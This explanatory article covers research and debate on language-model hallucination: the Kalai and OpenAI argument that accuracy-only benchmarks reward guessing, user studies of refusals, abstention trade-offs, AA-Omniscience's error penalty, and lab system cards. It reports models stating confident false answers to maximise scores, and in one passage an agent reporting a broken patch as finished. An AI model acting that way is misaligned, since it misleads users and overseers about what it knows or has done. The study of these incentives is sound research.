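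None of these experiments shows that leaderboards led companies to train chatbots with binary rewards. The LessWrong writer asked why leading models hallucinate less even as their benchmark scores rise, if developers train for those scores. A Hacker News commenter, cainxinth, doubted that a company whose business customers want reliability would sacrifice it for leaderboard rank. OpenAI's own example supports these doubts, since the company released gpt-5-thinking-mini although the model was slightly less accurate on SimpleQA than its predecessor.

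The blog post is more carefully worded than its critics sometimes acknowledge. OpenAI writes that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations" but encourage guessing. The evidence supports a modest version of the claim, that accuracy scores put developers of cautious models at a disadvantage and slow the adoption of such models. It doesn't establish that these scores are the main reason hallucinations persist.

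### The dispute over the word

Some critics rejected the term "hallucination". A reader commenting under Abbott's post quoted Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, who had earlier called language models "dream machines" and said that people speak of hallucination only when the dream is factually wrong. Commenters on Hacker News made the same argument about OpenAI's post. One, e3bc54b2, wrote that hallucination is all a language model does and that usefulness is the byproduct. Another, jrm4, thought the narrower meaning was dangerous because it suggests a "curable disease".

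A model uses the same process to generate true and false statements, and nothing in the preprint contradicts this. But as the commenter fumeux_fume replied, calling all output hallucination ignores that some models hallucinate much less than others. Llama made about a third as many errors with the three-way reward as with the binary one, and describing that difference would require another word if all its answers were called hallucinations. Romero also argued that the broad usage is counterproductive because it replaces the bounded engineering problem of reducing false answers with an open-ended search for some other technology that never gives them.

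Yona and colleagues would instead limit the word "hallucination" to errors that a model states without appropriate qualification. A wrong date offered as a guess would then be an error but not a hallucination, and a model could avoid hallucinating and still give answers it doubted. OpenAI's blog post defines hallucinations once as confident answers that aren't true and once, without mentioning confidence, as plausible but false statements.

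The preprint's abstract describes hallucinations as guesses that models make instead of admitting uncertainty. The LessWrong writer noticed that this makes part of the argument true almost by definition. If hallucinations are guesses made under uncertainty, and they survive training, then training must have rewarded guessing or not discouraged it enough. The theorem about base models avoids this problem because it applies to any set of errors. But the claim about benchmarks depends on the definition, since a penalty for guessing can only prevent errors that the model has some reason to doubt.

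## The cost of abstaining and the response of benchmark builders

A developer may not want its model to admit doubt, even when the doubt is justified. Wei Xing raised this objection in the same Conversation article in which Xing misread the theorem. Xing accepted that the paper's approach could reduce hallucinations, but thought it would ruin ChatGPT as a consumer product, because users accustomed to confident answers would soon leave if it said "I don't know" to even 30% of questions. Xing also thought the chatbot would cost more to run, since it would have to consider several possible responses and estimate its confidence in them. Xing made an exception for high-stakes uses such as medical diagnosis, where errors cost far more than the extra computation.

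The 30% is Xing's own extrapolation. Kalai and colleagues use a singleton rate of 20% as an example, but that is a share of the birthday facts in a training set, not of the questions people ask. Many requests to a chatbot, such as rewriting an email, don't depend on rare facts. Xing's evidence about users came from an air-quality monitoring project, in which people engaged less with displays that flagged uncertain readings. This suggests that people dislike uncertainty, but it doesn't show how much they would tolerate from a chatbot that answers most of their questions.

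### How users react to refusals

Better evidence came a year later from *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), in which Nahar, Lee and colleagues showed 599 adults in the United States a simulated chatbot's responses to 18 questions on subjects such as health, law and finance. One group saw nine true answers and nine hallucinations. The other groups saw two or four refusals, with or without a short reason, and the remaining responses were split evenly between true answers and hallucinations. Participants rated their satisfaction with each response from 1 to 5.

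They were most satisfied with true answers, then hallucinations, then refusals, although they rated hallucinations as less accurate than true answers. Refusals without a reason averaged about 1.2, close to the lowest possible rating. Adding a reason, such as "as I found conflicting information", raised the average to 1.9 when there were two refusals, but made no significant difference when there were four.

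This supports Xing's view that people would rather have an answer, even a doubtful one. But the effect on the whole session was small: average satisfaction was 3.38 for the chatbot that never refused and 3.21 for the one that refused twice and gave reasons, a barely significant difference. Refusals also didn't make people less satisfied with the other answers.

The experiment's design also put refusals at a disadvantage. Two refusals replaced one true answer and one false one, so the remaining answers were no more reliable than before. A model that abstains when in doubt should mostly drop false answers. Participants rated the refusing chatbot's answers no more accurate than those of the chatbot that never refused, which was correct in this experiment. They had nothing at stake and could not switch to a competitor, so the study can't show whether refusals would drive users away.

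The ratings suggest that better benchmarks would leave one incentive to guess in place. Developers often use people's preferences to train and compare models, and if users prefer a hallucination to a refusal, those preferences also reward guessing.

Even people who use AI for research disagreed about abstention. *Learning from AVA* (2026) describes interviews with users of an AI assistant that abstains from answering policy and development research questions when it lacks evidence. One user calls "I don't know" "half of the answer to what I am looking for". Another, tired of getting no answer, says "I'm just going to go and use Google". A third wanted the assistant to suggest where else to look, as a helpful colleague would. Such suggestions would make an abstention more useful without requiring the model to guess.

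### How many correct answers are lost

How much users lose when a model abstains also depends on which answers it withholds. In OpenAI's SimpleQA figures in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, the more cautious gpt-5-thinking-mini gives slightly fewer right answers than the older o4-mini (22% against 24%) but far fewer wrong ones (26% against 75%). With one point off per error, the newer model scores −4 and the older one −51. Even a penalty of a twentieth of a point would put the newer model ahead.

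Both scores are below zero, the score a model would get by always abstaining. But a one-point penalty counts an error as doing as much harm as a correct answer does good, and some errors do less harm than that, so a model that never answers wouldn't necessarily be more useful than gpt-5-thinking-mini.

In *Nature*, Kalai and colleagues ran a similar comparison again and added a condition in which the question said that only correct answers would earn credit. The results show roughly what the newer model's withheld answers were worth:

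| Model | Scoring stated in the question | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5-mini | None | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | Credit only for correct answers | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini | None | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| o4-mini | Credit only for correct answers | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

When GPT-5-mini guessed on nearly every question, its share of correct answers rose by 5.8 percentage points and its share of errors by 55.9, so fewer than one in ten of the additional answers were right. By abstaining, it had missed about a quarter of the correct answers it could have given but avoided nearly three quarters of the errors. When both models were told to guess, GPT-5-mini was more accurate than o4-mini, so its lower accuracy in the ordinary test came from caution rather than less knowledge.

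Yona and colleagues warned that models would have to withhold many correct answers to avoid errors. That happened here, but many users would accept the loss in exchange for fewer errors. But SimpleQA is unusually hard for these models. On easier questions, a model's low-confidence answers are probably right more often, so abstaining would discard more correct answers.

### The experiment in *Nature*

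The main experiment in the *Nature* version tested whether a developer would have reason to adopt a method that reduces hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues tested four leading models (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5) on all the SimpleQA questions. In their method, a model answers each question twice and then judges whether the two responses agree. The user gets the first response if they agree and "I don't know" if they don't.

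They scored the results both with closed rubrics and with open ones, which state the scoring in the question. The open rubrics offered partial credit for abstaining, for example half a point, which creates the same incentive as deducting one point per error. Each cell below gives the average score without the mitigation and then with it, on a scale where a correct answer earns 1 and an abstention earns 0:

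| Model | Closed, no penalty | Closed, penalty 1 | Open, no penalty | Open, penalty 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

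The mitigation lowered ordinary accuracy (first column) for every model. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 0.49 to 0.42, even though its errors fell from about 44% of questions to 14%. A developer who cared only about accuracy would reject this method, which removed two thirds of the errors. With an open rubric and a penalty of 1, the same method raised GPT-5's score from 0.18 to 0.30.

But the mitigation also helped all four models under the closed rubric with a penalty, and GPT-5 gained more there than under the open one, so a penalty alone was enough to favor the mitigation. The case for stating the rubric depends more on the third column, where the mitigation helps even without a penalty. Kalai and colleagues got this result by changing the mitigation. Because the question now told the model always to guess, the final step picked the better of the two responses when they disagreed, instead of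 abstaining. A model that knows the scoring can sensibly adapt in this way, but the researchers built part of the improvement into the test.

Stating the scoring rule in the questions affected scores even without the mitigation. With a penalty of 1, it raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.18. With no penalty, it raised Claude Opus 4.5's from 0.37 to 0.46, because Claude had been abstaining on about a third of the questions and now guessed. The models were still overconfident. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the mitigation, even though the questions stated the penalty, and would have done better by always abstaining.

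The experiment shows which scoring systems favor one mitigation on one set of short factual questions, but not that companies would train better models if leaderboards changed. Kalai and colleagues concede that closed rubrics are more realistic in one respect, because real users rarely state a confidence threshold. A model could learn to abstain when a question mentions a penalty and still guess when none is mentioned. The paper names GPT-5 as the OpenAI model used, but *Reproducing the experiments*, the instructions that accompany the code, lists GPT-5.2.

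The mitigation illustrates Xing's point about computing costs, because it attempts each question twice and compares the results, while an ordinary chatbot makes one attempt. But developers can reduce hallucinations in other ways. GPT-5-mini abstained on most SimpleQA questions without the mitigation, and Wei and colleagues trained models to abstain within a single response. With that approach, most of the added computation happens during training rather than each time someone asks a question. OpenAI also argued in its blog post that being calibrated takes much less computation than being accurate.

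### A benchmark that penalizes errors

The clearest response to the paper came from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. In November 2025 it released AA-Omniscience, a test of 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software engineering. Models answer without web access. A correct answer earns one point, an error loses one, and an abstention or partly correct answer earns nothing. The final score is the average multiplied by 100, so it ranges from −100 to 100.

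Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, cite the preprint as a reason for penalizing errors, so the penalty is at least partly a response to it. Their formula came from the 2024 paper that introduced SimpleQA. They adopted only part of the preprint's proposal. In their prompt, they instruct models to answer only if confident and tell them that abstaining is better than being wrong, but they don't state the size of the penalty. At launch, only three of 36 models scored above zero, so a model that always abstained would have come fourth.

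In its launch announcement, *AA-Omniscience* (2025), Artificial Analysis limited the argument for penalties to factual knowledge, writing that attempts that might fail can be useful in other work, such as coding new features. This conflicts with the preprint's proposal to add penalties to mainstream tests, including SWE-bench. A programmer can check a doubtful patch by running it, which is often easier than checking an invented fact. But an agent that reports a broken patch as finished can waste a lot of a programmer's time.

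AA-Omniscience also reports a hallucination rate. On its page for the current version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Artificial Analysis defines this as the number of wrong answers divided by the number of responses that were not fully correct, including abstentions. A model that answered every question and got 99% right and 1% wrong would therefore have a hallucination rate of 100%.

A low hallucination rate doesn't guarantee a good score either. In the original results, Claude 4.5 Haiku had a rate of 26% but answered only 16% of questions correctly, for a score of about −6. Gemini 3 Pro, by contrast, took first place soon after the launch with a score of 13. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* attributed this mainly to its accuracy, while hallucination rates remained high.

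By 1 November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon led with a score of 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. The best score at the original launch was 4.8, and the newer version is harder because Artificial Analysis removed questions that most models could answer.

Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%, and its score implies that it got about 22% of the questions wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon's score and its hallucination rate of 11% imply that it got about 59% right and only 5% wrong. The error penalty therefore put a less accurate but more cautious model first, as Kalai and colleagues wanted. The scores don't show whether Google trained Gemini to be cautious because of benchmarks like this one.

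### Changes to the main scoreboards

Artificial Analysis came closer to the paper's aim of changing the main scoreboards when it added AA-Omniscience to its Intelligence Index, a widely followed average of several benchmarks. Version 4.0 of the index also dropped MMLU-Pro, one of the ten benchmarks in the preprint's survey, according to the DeepLearning.AI article *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index*. The article describes a move from saturated knowledge tests to harder business tasks, so MMLU-Pro's binary grading was probably not why it was dropped.

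The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka reports that in version 5.0, AA-Omniscience accuracy counts for 10% of the index and the non-hallucination rate for 5%. The other 85% comes from other tests, mostly of practical work, coding and science. The 5% can be enough to make guessing lower a model's score. Suppose a model gets half the questions right and a quarter wrong, and abstains on the rest. It earns 5 of the index's 100 points for accuracy and, with a hallucination rate of 50%, another 2.5. If it guesses instead of abstaining and half the guesses are right, it earns 6.25 points for accuracy, but its hallucination rate rises to 100% and it loses the other 2.5 points. Its total falls from 7.5 points to 6.25.

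Artificial Analysis has also changed its version of a benchmark from the legal AI company Harvey, so that work containing a material hallucination now gets no credit even if it meets every other criterion. This penalizes hallucination but doesn't necessarily reward abstention, since a model that declined the task would presumably get no credit either. Artificial Analysis does not link the change to the paper.

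The survey in the *Nature* version doesn't show whether the ten original benchmarks have changed, because Kalai and colleagues consulted the leaderboards in June 2025, before they published the preprint. One of those leaderboards, the Open LLM Leaderboard, stopped updating that year, so later reforms could not have affected its rankings.

### What the laboratories report

Among the major AI companies, Anthropic came closest to the proposed scoring. Its 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a report on the model's abilities and safety, uses a "net score" that adds a point for each correct answer and subtracts one for each error. Kalai and colleagues call this arguably better than accuracy, but object that one fixed penalty can't suit every situation. The net score rewards any guess with more than a 50% chance of being right, which may be fine for a trivia question but not for a question about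 an elevator's capacity. The net score came after the preprint, but Kalai and colleagues do not present it as a response to their work.

Kalai and colleagues point out that Google still used SimpleQA accuracy as a headline figure when it announced Gemini 3 in November 2025, two months after the preprint. They add that this goes against the intentions of SimpleQA's creators, who designed its grading to separate errors from abstentions.

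OpenAI's reporting has moved toward real conversations. For the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company tested the model on ChatGPT conversations in which users had flagged factual errors by earlier models. It measured how often the new model made any error and how often the model repeated the flagged one. These cases are harder and more realistic than trivia questions, and an abstention doesn't count as an error. GPT-6 Astra made substantially fewer errors than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But the section on hallucinations gives no abstention rate, so readers can't tell how much of the improvement came from better knowledge and how much from answering less often. The SimpleQA table OpenAI used to explain the preprint a year earlier did separate these two effects.

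The same card reports that OpenAI lowers scores on its HealthBench medical tests when responses are long, because longer answers have more chances to satisfy the grading criteria. OpenAI does not give the models the details of this length penalty in their prompts, so the test has a closed rubric.
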